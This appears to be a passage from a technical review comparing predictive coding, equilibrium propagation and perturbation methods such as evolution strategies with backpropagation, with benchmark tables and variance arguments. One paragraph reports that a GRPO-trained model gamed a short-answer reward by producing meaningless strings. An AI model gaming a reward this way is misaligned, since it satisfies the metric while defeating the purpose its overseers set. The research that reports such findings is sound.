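Pinchetti and colleagues wrote a fast software library for predictive coding and used it to compare several versions with backpropagation on standard image tasks. Besides the basic method, they tried incremental predictive coding, which updates the weights at every settling step instead of waiting until the end, and versions that move the output slightly towards or away from the correct answer instead of clamping it there. The table gives the accuracy of the best version of predictive coding and the better of two backpropagation baselines:

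| Network | CIFAR-10: predictive coding | CIFAR-10: backpropagation | Tiny ImageNet: predictive coding | Tiny ImageNet: backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 89.47% | 89.43% | 46.40% | 44.90% |
| VGG-7 | 88.40% | 89.91% | 41.15% | 46.08% |
| VGG-9 | 87.19% | 90.02% | 41.59% | 45.66% |
| ResNet-18 | 70.44% | 93.21% | 15.95% | 58.00% |

Predictive coding matched backpropagation in the five-layer network and got worse with almost every increase in depth, while backpropagation did best in the deepest network. The benchmark's best Tiny ImageNet result was 53.60% top-1 error, from VGG-5. The 58.85% that later papers often quote comes from the deeper VGG-7. The comparison slightly favors predictive coding, because its result is the best of six versions, chosen by test accuracy, while backpropagation's is the best of only two.

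The researchers traced the problem to the way energy spreads. After the forward pass, all of it is in the output layer, and it has to spread down to the lower layers. In the chain, with a step size of 0.1, the first settling step moves only the upper activation, by 0.05. The second step moves the lower activation by 0.015 of the 0.43 it eventually has to move. With each further layer down, the first signal to arrive is multiplied by the step size again. With a step size of 0.01, the first signal to arrive ten layers down is scaled by a factor of $10^{-20}$. An ordinary 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so adding such a small change to an activation of 1 leaves it at exactly 1.

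Pinchetti and colleagues measured this in a small three-layer network. With a step size of 0.01, the first hidden layer had about a millionth of the energy of the last. A step size of 1 removed the imbalance but made accuracy much worse. The settings that trained best therefore left the early layers with almost no signal. This is tolerable in a five-layer network, but an eighteen-layer network performs very badly as a result.

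Predictive coding did better at reconstructing images. On CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, the incremental version had a reconstruction error of 0.0013, against 0.0033 for an autoencoder trained with backpropagation. The autoencoder had six layers because it needs an encoder to compress the image as well as a decoder to rebuild it. The predictive coding network finds the compressed version by settling, which takes more computation for every image. It had only three layers, so the experiment doesn't show how predictive coding performs in deeper networks.

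### Repairs for deep networks

*ePC* (Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues, 2025) removed the signal decay by having the settling process adjust the errors and computing the activations from them. In the chain, the lower activation becomes $2 + \epsilon_1$, the upper one becomes three times that plus $\epsilon_2$, and the output follows from both. The gradients of the energy with respect to the two errors are 1.5 and 0.5 at the first step, so every layer gets its full signal immediately. The settled state is provably the same as before. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) reports that this makes the simulations more than 100 times faster.

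But 1.5 and 0.5 are backpropagation's error signals, and the method computes them by backpropagation. *Error-Based Bidirectional Predictive Coding Enables Deep, 4-Bit Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) explains that each settling step is a forward pass followed by a backward pass through the whole network. One weight update therefore takes several rounds of backpropagation. Goemaere and colleagues acknowledge that a physical circuit can't implement this version directly, and offer it as a faster way to simulate circuits that run the original one.

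Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, kept the original variables. They changed how strongly each layer's error counts as the settling proceeds, which helps the signal pass through the network. They also used a different objective for the weight updates, because they suspected that updates based on the settled activations accumulate errors with depth. The early layers still had far less energy than the later ones, but the network could now fit its training data. According to Kerjan and colleagues, the method reached 44.69% top-1 error on Tiny ImageNet, nearly nine points lower than the 2024 benchmark. The benchmark's ResNet-18 had 42.00% error with backpropagation.

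Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, identified two other obstacles. The first is that the energy curves much more steeply in some directions than in others. In the chain, the curvature is 34 times greater in one direction than in another. A step size small enough for the steep direction makes slow progress along the shallow one, and even the best fixed step size needs nearly 80 steps to get 99% of the way to the minimum. Innocenti and colleagues found that the difference in curvature grows with width and especially with depth, and that it gets worse during training. Using the Adam optimiser did not help. The second obstacle, which was already known and also affects backpropagation, is that the activations of the forward pass can shrink towards zero or explode in a deep network with standard starting weights.

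Their method, μPC, fixes only the second. It multiplies each layer by a constant that depends on the network's width and depth, following a recipe designed for backpropagation. With these constants, predictive coding trained residual networks of up to 128 layers, and settings tuned on a 16-layer network also worked at 128 layers. As far as they knew, no one had trained networks that deep with a local algorithm before. However, the networks were fully connected and the tasks were MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, on which networks with a few layers already do well. The experiments therefore show that depth alone need not make training unstable, but not that predictive coding can benefit from the depth. Innocenti and colleagues also analyse a regime where, for linear residual networks with random weights, the settled energy approaches the ordinary loss and the method turns into backpropagation.

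Two papers from 2026 also change how the error travels. In *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, Seely and Gould (2026) have each layer keep a running total of its past errors, and these totals gradually take over carrying the error signal. In linear networks, the settled state then gives exactly the same gradient as backpropagation. In nonlinear networks, they report matching backpropagation's performance at depths of up to 128 layers. They say that credit diffuses slowly through the network in ordinary predictive coding but travels straight across it in their version. *Error Highways* (2026) adds shortcuts that carry feedback past intermediate layers, much as skip connections carry activations.

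### Removing automatic differentiation

Most simulations of predictive coding compute the product $D_{l+1}^{T}\epsilon_{l+1}$ with automatic differentiation, the software that also performs backpropagation. In July 2026, Shen and Li (2026), in *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks*, replaced this with an explicit formula. For a layer that multiplies by weights $W$, normalises and applies a nonlinearity,

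$$D^{T}\epsilon = W^{T}\big(s \odot \sigma'(a) \odot \epsilon\big),$$

where $s$ is the scaling factor of the normalisation, held fixed while the errors settle. A layer could have all three factors at hand, provided its backward connections have the same weights as its forward ones.

That proviso is weight transport. Shen and Li acknowledge that the formula is the standard chain rule. Their contribution is to point out which of its parts are local. They list weight symmetry as a limitation and suggest combining the formula with learned feedback weights. Two other parts of the method are not strictly local or exact. The limit on the size of the weights requires information about the whole matrix, and an approximation in the pooling layers lowered the score by about 1.25 points.

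Their control experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with earlier results on feedback alignment. A five-layer network reached 27.4% accuracy with random backward weights, 81.6% with the transposed weights alone, 88.3% with the transposed weights and the derivative of the nonlinearity, and 89.0% with automatic differentiation.

The method is the first form of predictive coding whose accuracy rose consistently with depth. These are the CIFAR-100 results that Shen and Li compare:

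| Training method | VGG-5 | VGG-9 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental predictive coding | 56.07% | 44.76% | 29.45% |
| Qi and colleagues | 66.85% | 60.59% | – |
| Goemaere and colleagues | 63.39% | 60.65% | 69.47% |
| Shen and Li | 65.64% | 70.32% | 71.07% |
| Backpropagation, 2024 benchmark | 66.28% | 65.51% | 72.32% |
| Backpropagation, tuned by Shen and Li | 64.09% | 71.90% | 70.22% |

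The rows use different training recipes, so the fairest comparison is between Shen and Li's method and their own backpropagation baseline. Neither is consistently ahead. On Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 reached 61.1% accuracy with their method and 59.2% with backpropagation, with one run each.

Matching backpropagation is less surprising because the published algorithm keeps the values from the forward pass fixed while the errors settle, which is one of the two conditions for equality. The settled errors are therefore the ones backpropagation would compute, apart from the pooling approximation and a cap on the output error. Shen and Li hypothesise that settling may also act as mild regularisation. They attribute the gains with depth to the local formula rather than the training recipe, but this is hard to reconcile with their own control, in which automatic differentiation was slightly more accurate.

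### Equilibrium propagation

Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, found a way to get gradients from almost any system that settles into a state of balanced energy, including physical ones such as networks of resistors. The system first settles freely, and its output is the prediction. Training then adds a small multiple of the cost $C$ to the energy,

$$F = E + \beta C,$$

and lets the system settle again. A positive $\beta$ nudges the output towards the correct answer, and a negative one nudges it away. The change in the settled state reveals how each weight affects the cost. The simplest estimate compares one nudged state with the free one. The centred scheme compares two opposite nudges, which cancels the largest part of the approximation error:

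$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial W} \approx \frac{1}{2\beta}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial W}\Big|_{+\beta} - \frac{\partial F}{\partial W}\Big|_{-\beta}\right]$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, a single positive nudge in the chain gives an estimated gradient of (1.449, 0.959, 5.750). The centred scheme gives (1.502, 1.002, 6.011), within 0.2% of the true gradient of (1.5, 1, 6).

Kerjan and colleagues applied this to predictive coding networks, where a forward pass gives the free state without any settling. All errors are zero in that state, so it contributes nothing to the estimate, and a one-sided scheme needs only the nudged state. An alternative that takes less compute than the centred scheme is to pick the sign of the nudge at random for each example, so that the approximation errors tend to cancel over many examples.

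They also changed how the network settles. Each update sets a layer's activations to the prediction from below plus the pull from above. This is gradient descent with a step size of 1, the value that had harmed accuracy in the 2024 benchmark. It failed here too when all layers were updated at once, but worked when the even layers were updated before the odd ones. In the chain, three such rounds bring the activations to within about 3% of their final displacement, because a single update makes a layer's error equal to $D_{l+1}^{T}\epsilon_{l+1}$, which is a step of backpropagation's recursion.

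Nudging the output and clamping it partway to the answer worked about equally well on CIFAR-100, but nudging with the cross-entropy cost was clearly better on ImageNet 32×32. This is another choice that mattered much more on the larger dataset. With cross-entropy nudging, a five-layer network had 60.0% top-1 error on ImageNet 32×32, compared with 59.8% for backpropagation.

### The ImageNet result

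The main experiment used VGG10, a network with eight convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, on full-resolution ImageNet. The researchers first tuned the settings both methods share, then those specific to equilibrium propagation.

| Training method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium propagation, random sign | 34.73% | 14.02% | 10 days |
| Equilibrium propagation, centred | 33.81% | 13.23% | 18 days |
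| Backpropagation | 32.35% | 12.20% | 36 hours |

Earlier work had stopped at ImageNet 32×32 for equilibrium propagation, where the best top-1 error was 54.0%, and at Tiny ImageNet for predictive coding. Unlike most of the large image results for direct feedback alignment, this result does not rely on blocks, so no gradient crosses more than one layer at a time. The baseline is also reasonable. It is far better than the seven-layer networks that Bartunov and colleagues and Dalm and colleagues used to test target propagation, and both methods beat AlexNet's original top-5 error of 15.3%.

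However, the network is small and old-fashioned by current standards, with ten layers and no batch normalisation. Even when trained with backpropagation, its error is more than eight percentage points higher than a well-trained ResNet-50's. Adding two skip connections gave almost the same results, 33.92% against 32.40%. Kerjan and colleagues expect deep residual networks with batch normalisation to do better, but these would take much longer to settle, and they left that to future work.

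A gap of 1.5 points would be acceptable if it stayed constant. Equilibrium propagation showed almost no gap in the five-layer networks and a small one in the ten-layer network, which was also the first to use full-sized images. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Better settings might close the gap, since the estimated gradient approaches the true one as the nudge shrinks. But the nudge must also be large enough that rounding doesn't erase the signal as it travels down through the layers. In the five-layer network, any nudge strength between 0.0002 and 0.1 worked about equally well. That range would probably be narrower in a deeper network.

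These results all come from simulations on GPUs. Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether hardware could efficiently reproduce either the energy of a predictive coding network or the way their network settles. They also found that the settled state often had a higher total energy than the starting state, so it may be a saddle point rather than a minimum. The gradient formula holds at either, but a physical system that simply relaxes to lower energy would not stay at a saddle point.

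They draw a narrower conclusion, which the evidence supports. Simulations of equilibrium propagation in physical networks have struggled to scale, and the cause could be the training method or the networks. The method works on ImageNet in a conventional network, so the physical networks are now the more likely cause.

### How long settling takes

On digital hardware, settling makes predictive coding much slower than backpropagation. In the 2024 benchmark, an epoch took 5.33 seconds with predictive coding and 1.61 with backpropagation for VGG-5 on CIFAR-100, and 54.6 seconds and 7.6 for VGG-7 on Tiny ImageNet. Shen and Li's method took about three times as long as backpropagation on VGG-5 and more than four times as long on ResNet-18. They could reduce the training time by doing one sweep through the layers instead of 20, which lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 88.25% to 87.64%. But a single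 sweep from the top layer to the bottom is close to an ordinary backward pass.

On ImageNet, the centred scheme took 12 times as long as backpropagation, and the random-sign scheme took nearly 7 times as long. Kerjan and colleagues say that compiling their code would probably speed it up, but most of the difference seems to come from the number of operations. They found that the best number of settling rounds is about equal to the number of layers, and used ten. Each round needs at least one forward and one backward multiplication in every layer. The centred scheme uses 20 rounds in total, so it needs at least as much computation as 40 forward passes, about 13 times the three that backpropagation needs.

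This ratio gets worse with depth. If the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of layers, a 100-layer network would need more than 130 times as much computation as backpropagation under the centred scheme, or about 67 times as much with random signs. Direct feedback alignment was at least expected to reduce the computation per update. Equilibrium propagation on a GPU uses much more computation than backpropagation and gives a slightly worse result, so backpropagation is the better choice on GPUs at any compute budget.

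Running all the layers in parallel would not change this much. In Kerjan and colleagues' scheme, the signal moves two layers per round, one in each half. Even with a processor for every layer, the signal would still have to cross the whole network, which takes at least as many steps as a backward pass. The case for these methods therefore depends on devices that settle through their own physics, quickly and with little energy. Kerjan and colleagues refer readers to Zahid, Guo and Fountas (2023) for a critical evaluation of whether predictive coding has any such advantage in hardware.

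### Does settling first improve learning?

Some researchers think the moved activations are a benefit rather than an error. Song and colleagues argued in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2024 that working out the activations before changing the weights is a better principle for learning than backpropagation. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (Innocenti, 2025) lists advantages researchers have claimed for predictive coding, including faster learning, better online learning (from one example at a time) and better continual learning (of new tasks without losing old ones).

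The chain gives some idea of why predictive coding might learn faster. With a learning rate of 0.1, backpropagation overshoots to −0.54, while predictive coding ends at 2.15, close to the target of 2. But most of this difference comes from the size of the step, because settling has made the error signals 3.5 times smaller. With a learning rate 3.5 times smaller, backpropagation ends at 1.91, slightly closer to the target than predictive coding.

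The factor of 3.5 is $1 + 0.5^2 + 1.5^2$, where 0.5 and 1.5 are the effects of the two hidden activations on the output. Predictive coding therefore takes shorter steps when the output is more sensitive to these activations, without anyone adjusting the learning rate. Innocenti shows that it approximates a trust-region method, which limits each step to the region where its approximation of the loss is reliable. He also finds that, in fully connected networks, the energy after settling is easier to descend than the ordinary loss and less prone to vanishing gradients.

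These theoretical advantages are real, but they have not produced better large networks. Innocenti, who works on scaling predictive coding, writes that researchers have not observed the benefits consistently. In his thesis, he identifies training networks of more than ten layers on datasets such as ImageNet as the main challenge, with language models further off still. The methods that have scaled best also give up most of the benefits that settling was supposed to provide. Kerjan and colleagues nudge the output so weakly that the activations hardly move, and Shen and Li hold the activations fixed.

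The name "predictive coding" also covers a different kind of network. *Local learning is all you need* (Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig, 2026) trains a stack of modules on video, with each module learning to predict its own next input and tell it apart from other inputs. In the strictly local version, no gradient passes between modules, so this is closer to training with layer-wise objectives. With a simple nearest-neighbour classifier, the features it learned identified actions in one video dataset with 82.8% accuracy, against 81.9% for the same architecture trained with backpropagation throughout. On a harder dataset, using a linear classifier, local learning reached 3.8% and backpropagation 4.3%. A ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet images reached 88.1% on the first test and 10.2% on the second. Gütlin et al. mention resistance to forgetting as a potential advantage of local learning,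 but say nobody has investigated it systematically.

### Transformers

Equilibrium propagation needs a network with an energy function, which a standard transformer lacks, so researchers have redesigned attention. *Sequence Learning Using Equilibrium Propagation* (2022) builds an attention mechanism from modern Hopfield networks, a type of associative memory with an energy function, and puts it inside a recurrent network that settles into a stable state. In 2026, Høier, Kerjan and Scellier presented a convergent energy transformer at a workshop.

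*An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) adapts that model and gives its energy function. The attention part is

$$-\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{t}\log\sum_{s}\exp\big(\gamma\, q_t \cdot k_s\big),$$

where $q_t$ and $k_s$ are the query and key vectors of tokens $t$ and $s$, as in ordinary attention, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply attention focuses on the best match. The energy is lower when each token's query matches some other token's key. But the model has no separate value vectors, which carry the content that ordinary attention passes between tokens, and it settles a single set of token activations instead of computing a stack of blocks. The paper's own subject is a transformer made of transistors that learns to work out a rule from examples in its input. A simpler network of resistors could not learn that task.

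The latest generative work is also at an early stage. *PotentialEP* (2026) uses equilibrium propagation to train image generators at CIFAR scale, with three settling phases per training example.

Predictive coding can in principle use a standard transformer, because any differentiable layer can make the predictions. Shen and Li note that their formula applies directly to a transformer's fully connected layers but not to attention, where the derivatives depend on the data in a more complicated way. They did not test it on either. No one appears to have trained a language model of significant size with predictive coding or equilibrium propagation, or to have measured how the loss of language models trained with these methods falls with compute. A transformer with 100 blocks has several hundred layers in sequence, so without faster ways of settling, even a modest experiment would take far more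 computation than training the same model with backpropagation.

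## Can large language models be trained by trial perturbations instead of gradients?

Perturbation methods use no backward pass and learn only from how random changes to the weights affect the loss. In 2025, several groups used them to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters, a scale most researchers had thought out of reach. Attempts to train language models from scratch this way have gone much worse.

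### Three ways to estimate a gradient

Choose a random direction $v$, with one random number for each weight. If $g$ is the true gradient, moving the weights a small distance along $v$ changes the loss at the rate $g \cdot v$, which is a single number. Multiplying the direction by this slope gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

$$\hat g = (g \cdot v)\, v$$

Zeroth-order methods measure the slope with two forward passes, one on each side of the current weights $w$:

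$$g \cdot v \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(w + \epsilon v) - \mathcal{L}(w - \epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}$$

In the three-weight chain, moving the weights forward and then backward along the direction (1, 1, −1) with $\epsilon = 0.01$ gives losses of 0.4652 and 0.5351. The slope is therefore about −3.5, and the estimated gradient is (−3.5, −3.5, 3.5). The true gradient is (1.5, 1, 6), so two of the three signs are wrong. A small enough step against the estimate still lowers the loss, because the estimate never points more than 90 degrees away from the true gradient.

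The errors also cancel over many directions. If every entry of $v$ is 1 or −1, there are only three other directions to try on the chain, because reversing a direction gives the same estimate. Their estimates are (8.5, 8.5, 8.5), (6.5, −6.5, 6.5) and (−5.5, 5.5, 5.5). The average of all four estimates is exactly the true gradient, (1.5, 1, 6).

The forward-gradient method computes the exact slope in one longer forward pass, using the same forward-mode differentiation as GrAPE. It requires a differentiable network, while finite differences work on anything that produces a loss.

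Evolution strategies create a population of $N$ perturbed copies of the model, score each copy, and add up the perturbations in proportion to the scores:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} R_n v_n$$

$\alpha$ is the learning rate and $R_n$ is the score of copy $n$, usually measured relative to the population's average. The method improves the average score near the current weights, so it can use scores that change abruptly, such as whether an answer is right or wrong. With small perturbations, it is close to the other two methods. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that the expected update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows, if the perturbations shrink faster than one over the square root of that number.

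Zeroth-order methods and evolution strategies need little more memory than running the model, because they store no activations and can regenerate each random direction from the random number generator's seed. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) reports that training the 30-billion-parameter OPT-30B takes about 600 GB of GPU memory with backpropagation and the Adam optimiser, and about 60 GB with forward passes only.

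### Noise in a billion dimensions

Suppose the entries of $v$ are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the model has $d$ weights. The estimate is right on average, but it is far too long. To see this, rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along the first one. The slope is then $|g|\,v_1$, and the expected squared length of the estimate is

$$|g|^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[v_1^2\,(v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots + v_d^2)\big] = |g|^2\,\big(3 + (d-1)\big) = (d+2)\,|g|^2,$$

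because the average of $v_1^4$ is 3 and each of the other $d-1$ products averages 1. Of this total, the true gradient accounts for $|g|^2$ and noise for the remaining $(d+1)|g|^2$. In a model with a billion weights, the noise is therefore about 32,000 times as long as the signal.

Training can tolerate some random noise. Moskovitz and colleagues added a noise vector about as long as the gradient, and it hardly harmed ImageNet training. But averaging over $n$ random directions only divides the squared length of the noise by $n$, so a model with a billion weights would need about a billion directions per update to reduce the noise to that level. Changing the weights one at a time would take a similar number of forward passes and give nearly the exact gradient.

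Taking many small steps instead also averages out the noise, but it still requires a lot of computation. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, trained a language model with 8.3 million parameters using 64, 256 or 1,024 directions per update. After about 150 GPU-hours, the losses were 2.00, 2.11 and 2.00, respectively. Using more directions made each update more accurate but didn't improve the results overall, because there was time for fewer updates.

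How much the noise slows training depends on the shape of the loss. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves, then a step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on average by approximately

$$-\eta\,|g|^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big(|g|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H) + 2\,g^{T} H g\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures over all directions. If the loss curves equally in all $d$ directions, the best step is $d+2$ times smaller than with the exact gradient, and progress per step is $d+2$ times slower. If it curves in only 100 directions and is flat in the rest, the slowdown is about 102, however many weights the model has. The noise is still enormous, but nearly all of it moves the weights in directions that don't affect the loss. The number of directions that matter is the effective dimension, and perturbation methods are practical only where it is small.

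### Searching in fewer dimensions

Perturbing activations instead of weights can reduce the noise. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but each weight's gradient is an input activation times an error signal, and the activations are already known. Only the 1,000 error signals have to be estimated. In *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses*, Ren, Kornblith and colleagues (2022) point out that each example in a batch can also have its own perturbation. Giving each example its own perturbed weights would require a separate matrix multiplication for each. With a batch of 100, the two advantages together reduce the variance in this layer by a factor of up to 100,000. In exchange, the computer has to store activations again.

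The variance still grows with the width of the network, so Ren and colleagues also gave the network many separate losses. They divided it by depth into blocks, by position into image patches, and by channel into groups, so that each loss trained only a few units. Forward gradients then matched backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they fell short of backpropagation but did significantly better than methods with random feedback weights, which perform poorly there. Local losses also bring back the weakness of forward-forward, because no layer learns what the later layers need.

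Another option is to make an informed guess at the direction. *Can Forward Gradient Match Backpropagation?* (2023) takes the guess from the gradient of a local loss, computed by backpropagating through a small side network. In its tests on ResNet-18, deeper blocks had higher losses when the guesses were purely random. The informed guesses worked better, but they require some backpropagation.

### Fine-tuning with forward passes

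Fine-tuning adjusts a model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. In 2023, Malladi and colleagues introduced MeZO, a zeroth-order method that fine-tunes language models with two forward passes per update. Sarkar and colleagues say that work on MeZO and related methods reported performance comparable to ordinary fine-tuning on supervised tasks. However, MeZO could take 100,000 steps.

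*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, September 2025) applied evolution strategies to all the weights of seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more copies for models with a few million parameters, but this experiment used only 30. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target.

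They compared the results with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO has the model write several answers to each question, then uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. All methods used the same number of training evaluations. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy rose by 36.4 percentage points with evolution strategies, 21.4 with the better version of GRPO and 17.9 with PPO. Evolution strategies raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while neither reinforcement learning method got it above 0.5%.

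Qiu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from where the randomness enters. Reinforcement learning picks each token at random, so a long answer involves hundreds of random choices, and a single reward at the end is the only feedback on all of them. In evolution strategies, each copy of the model is randomly perturbed once and then answers deterministically, so the length of the answer adds no noise.

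They also rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for short answers without checking whether the answers were right. When trained using GRPO with little or no penalty for departing from the original model, it sometimes exploited this reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. It never did this in the runs that used evolution strategies, which had no such penalty. They suggest this is because evolution strategies favour weights whose close variants also score well, so an exploit that works only at one exact setting gains little. This resistance to exploits would be valuable if it held in general, but the evidence comes from one simple task.

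Sarkar and colleagues made much larger populations practical with a method called EGGROLL. Ordinarily, each copy needs its own full set of perturbed matrices, which GPUs multiply slowly. EGGROLL builds each perturbation from two thin matrices, $E = AB^{T}/\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the number of columns in each. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and $r = 1$, a perturbation takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The GPU does the large multiplication by the original weights in one batch for all copies, then adds a correction for each copy that takes little computation. EGGROLL reached up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model. The update adds up many different perturbations, so it can still change the weights in every direction.

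With the same hardware and training time, EGGROLL brought a 1.5-billion-parameter recurrent model to 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO. Using a recurrent model helped because EGGROLL could fit 1,024 answers in memory at once on each GPU, while GRPO could fit 64. On transformers, the two methods performed about equally well. Sarkar and colleagues also fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model, raising its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 13% to 30%. They had no GRPO result for comparison because GRPO needed too much memory.

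### A replication, and forgetting

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two of the smaller models, using the evolution strategies code from 2025 and a different implementation of GRPO. They added three sets of mathematics problems to Countdown. GRPO did better in seven of the eight combinations of model and task, usually by 3 or 4 points. The Countdown results suggest why the two papers disagree:

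| Model | Experiment | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

For the Llama model, evolution strategies scored about the same in both papers, but GRPO scored 14.5% in the first and 37.6% in the second. Much of the large advantage reported in 2025 probably came from a weak baseline, although Qiu and colleagues had tuned GRPO separately for each model. Abdi and colleagues say that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation could explain the discrepancy. Their results still support the more surprising claim that 30 random perturbations per update are enough to fine-tune a model with more than a billion weights.

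They also found that as the Qwen model trained on Countdown with evolution strategies, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by about 10%. HellaSwag accuracy kept falling even after Countdown accuracy had levelled off at about 200 updates. It stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 updates, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from their starting values as GRPO had. GRPO left around 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while evolution strategies changed nearly all of them.

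The variance argument offers a likely explanation. Most of each update is noise in directions that don't affect the Countdown score, so training doesn't correct it. Some of those directions matter for other abilities, which gradually deteriorate. If this is right, larger populations should reduce the forgetting. Abdi and colleagues note that they used only 30 copies and tested only one earlier ability. In the experiment on short answers, Qiu and colleagues had found that the model's outputs changed less under evolution strategies than under GRPO. But they measured this on prompts similar to the training task, where damage to unrelated abilities might not show.

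### Pretraining from scratch

The most direct test of perturbation methods in pretraining also gave the most discouraging result. In *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a 355-million-parameter transformer on web text, once with a MeZO-style method and once with backpropagation. After the same number of steps, the loss was below 3.0 with backpropagation and about 8.5 with the MeZO-style method, which had almost stopped improving after the first few thousand steps. A loss of 3.0 is equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 8.5 to choosing among about 4,900. A model that ignored context and predicted each token only from its overall frequency would probably have a loss below 8.5.

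In the best-known positive result, Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to pretrain a small recurrent model to predict text one character at a time. The model had six layers of width 256 and used only 8-bit integers, which make backpropagation difficult. With a population of 1,048,576 copies, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained with backpropagation.

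This was an improvement per example of text, but not per unit of compute, since the largest population needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the baseline. The baseline was also weak, because it used plain gradient descent instead of Adam and only 16 sequences per batch. Both models were poor in absolute terms. For comparison, Ma and colleagues' backpropagation run reached a loss below 3.0 per token on a different dataset. A GPT-2 token averages about four bytes, so a loss of 3.0 is roughly 1.1 bits per byte.

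The population size fits the variance argument. A transformer with six layers of width 256 has just under 5 million weights, not counting its token tables. If the recurrent model is about as large, a million directions reduce the noise to about twice the length of the signal. A population of two, which is comparable to MeZO, did much worse on the same data. Keeping the same noise-to-signal ratio in a model with 250 billion weights would take more than 50 billion copies per update.

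*EA4LLM* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports using evolution strategies to optimise models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from the pretraining stage onwards. The evidence is falling loss curves on up to 10,000 lines of a novel, with a population of 30 and no backpropagation run for comparison. The written algorithm also lists pretrained parameters as its input, so it is unclear where training started. Even a model that starts from random weights can lower its loss considerably by learning which tokens are common, as the stalled 355-million-parameter model shows. The paper is good evidence that the method saves memory, but not that it can pretrain a useful language model.

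The most careful pretraining experiments are much smaller. In their study of sharding, Chaubard and colleagues split a recurrent language model into experts, each with its own loss and its own part of the training text. Perturbing one expert then adds no noise to the estimates for the others, so splitting the model into $N$ equal experts reduces the relative variance to about $1/N$ of its original value. With about 8.4 million parameters and 150 GPU-hours, two experts reached a loss of 1.76 nats per byte (2.5 bits). A single network reached between 2.00 and 2.11, and their own version of EGGROLL reached 2.21. However, the experts no longer learn jointly, which is also true of layers with separate objectives. The main comparison covers only zeroth-order methods, so it doesn't show how far they remain behind backpropagation. The output layer also still learned from its exact gradient.

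But Chaubard and Kochenderfer (2025) report in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization* that zeroth-order training of recurrent networks converged as fast as backpropagation or up to 19 times faster. Recurrent networks favour zeroth-order methods because backpropagation has to store activations for every step of a long input. A year later, however, the same two researchers and Ré wrote that zeroth-order methods struggle to improve the loss as models grow, and their pretraining experiments stop at about 8 million parameters.

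*Position* (2026), a position paper, describes zeroth-order optimisation in its title as "underexplored, not underpowered". Large-scale work is indeed scarce, and nobody seems to have established a compute-optimal frontier yet. Better-structured perturbations have already brought large improvements, but the estimator's noise inherently grows with dimension, so further tuning won't remove that growth. Progress depends on keeping the effective dimension small.

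Ma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion but used forward passes differently. Their method computes the gradient with backpropagation and uses forward passes in 512 random directions per step only to estimate how sharply the loss curves for each weight. This estimate sets the size of each weight's step, which matters less than its direction. A model with 770 million parameters reached the baseline's loss in 3.9 hours instead of 7.5, assuming idle machines do the extra forward passes. Forward passes may therefore be a useful supplement to backpropagation in pretraining.

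### Why fine-tuning is so much easier

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of weights being trained. Fine-tuning can train only a small set of added weights, about 790,000 for their 355-million-parameter model, while pretraining has to train every weight. The expected alignment between a single random estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, where $d$ is the number of weights trained. This is 0.0009 for the added weights and 0.00004 for the full model. Their measurements matched both figures.

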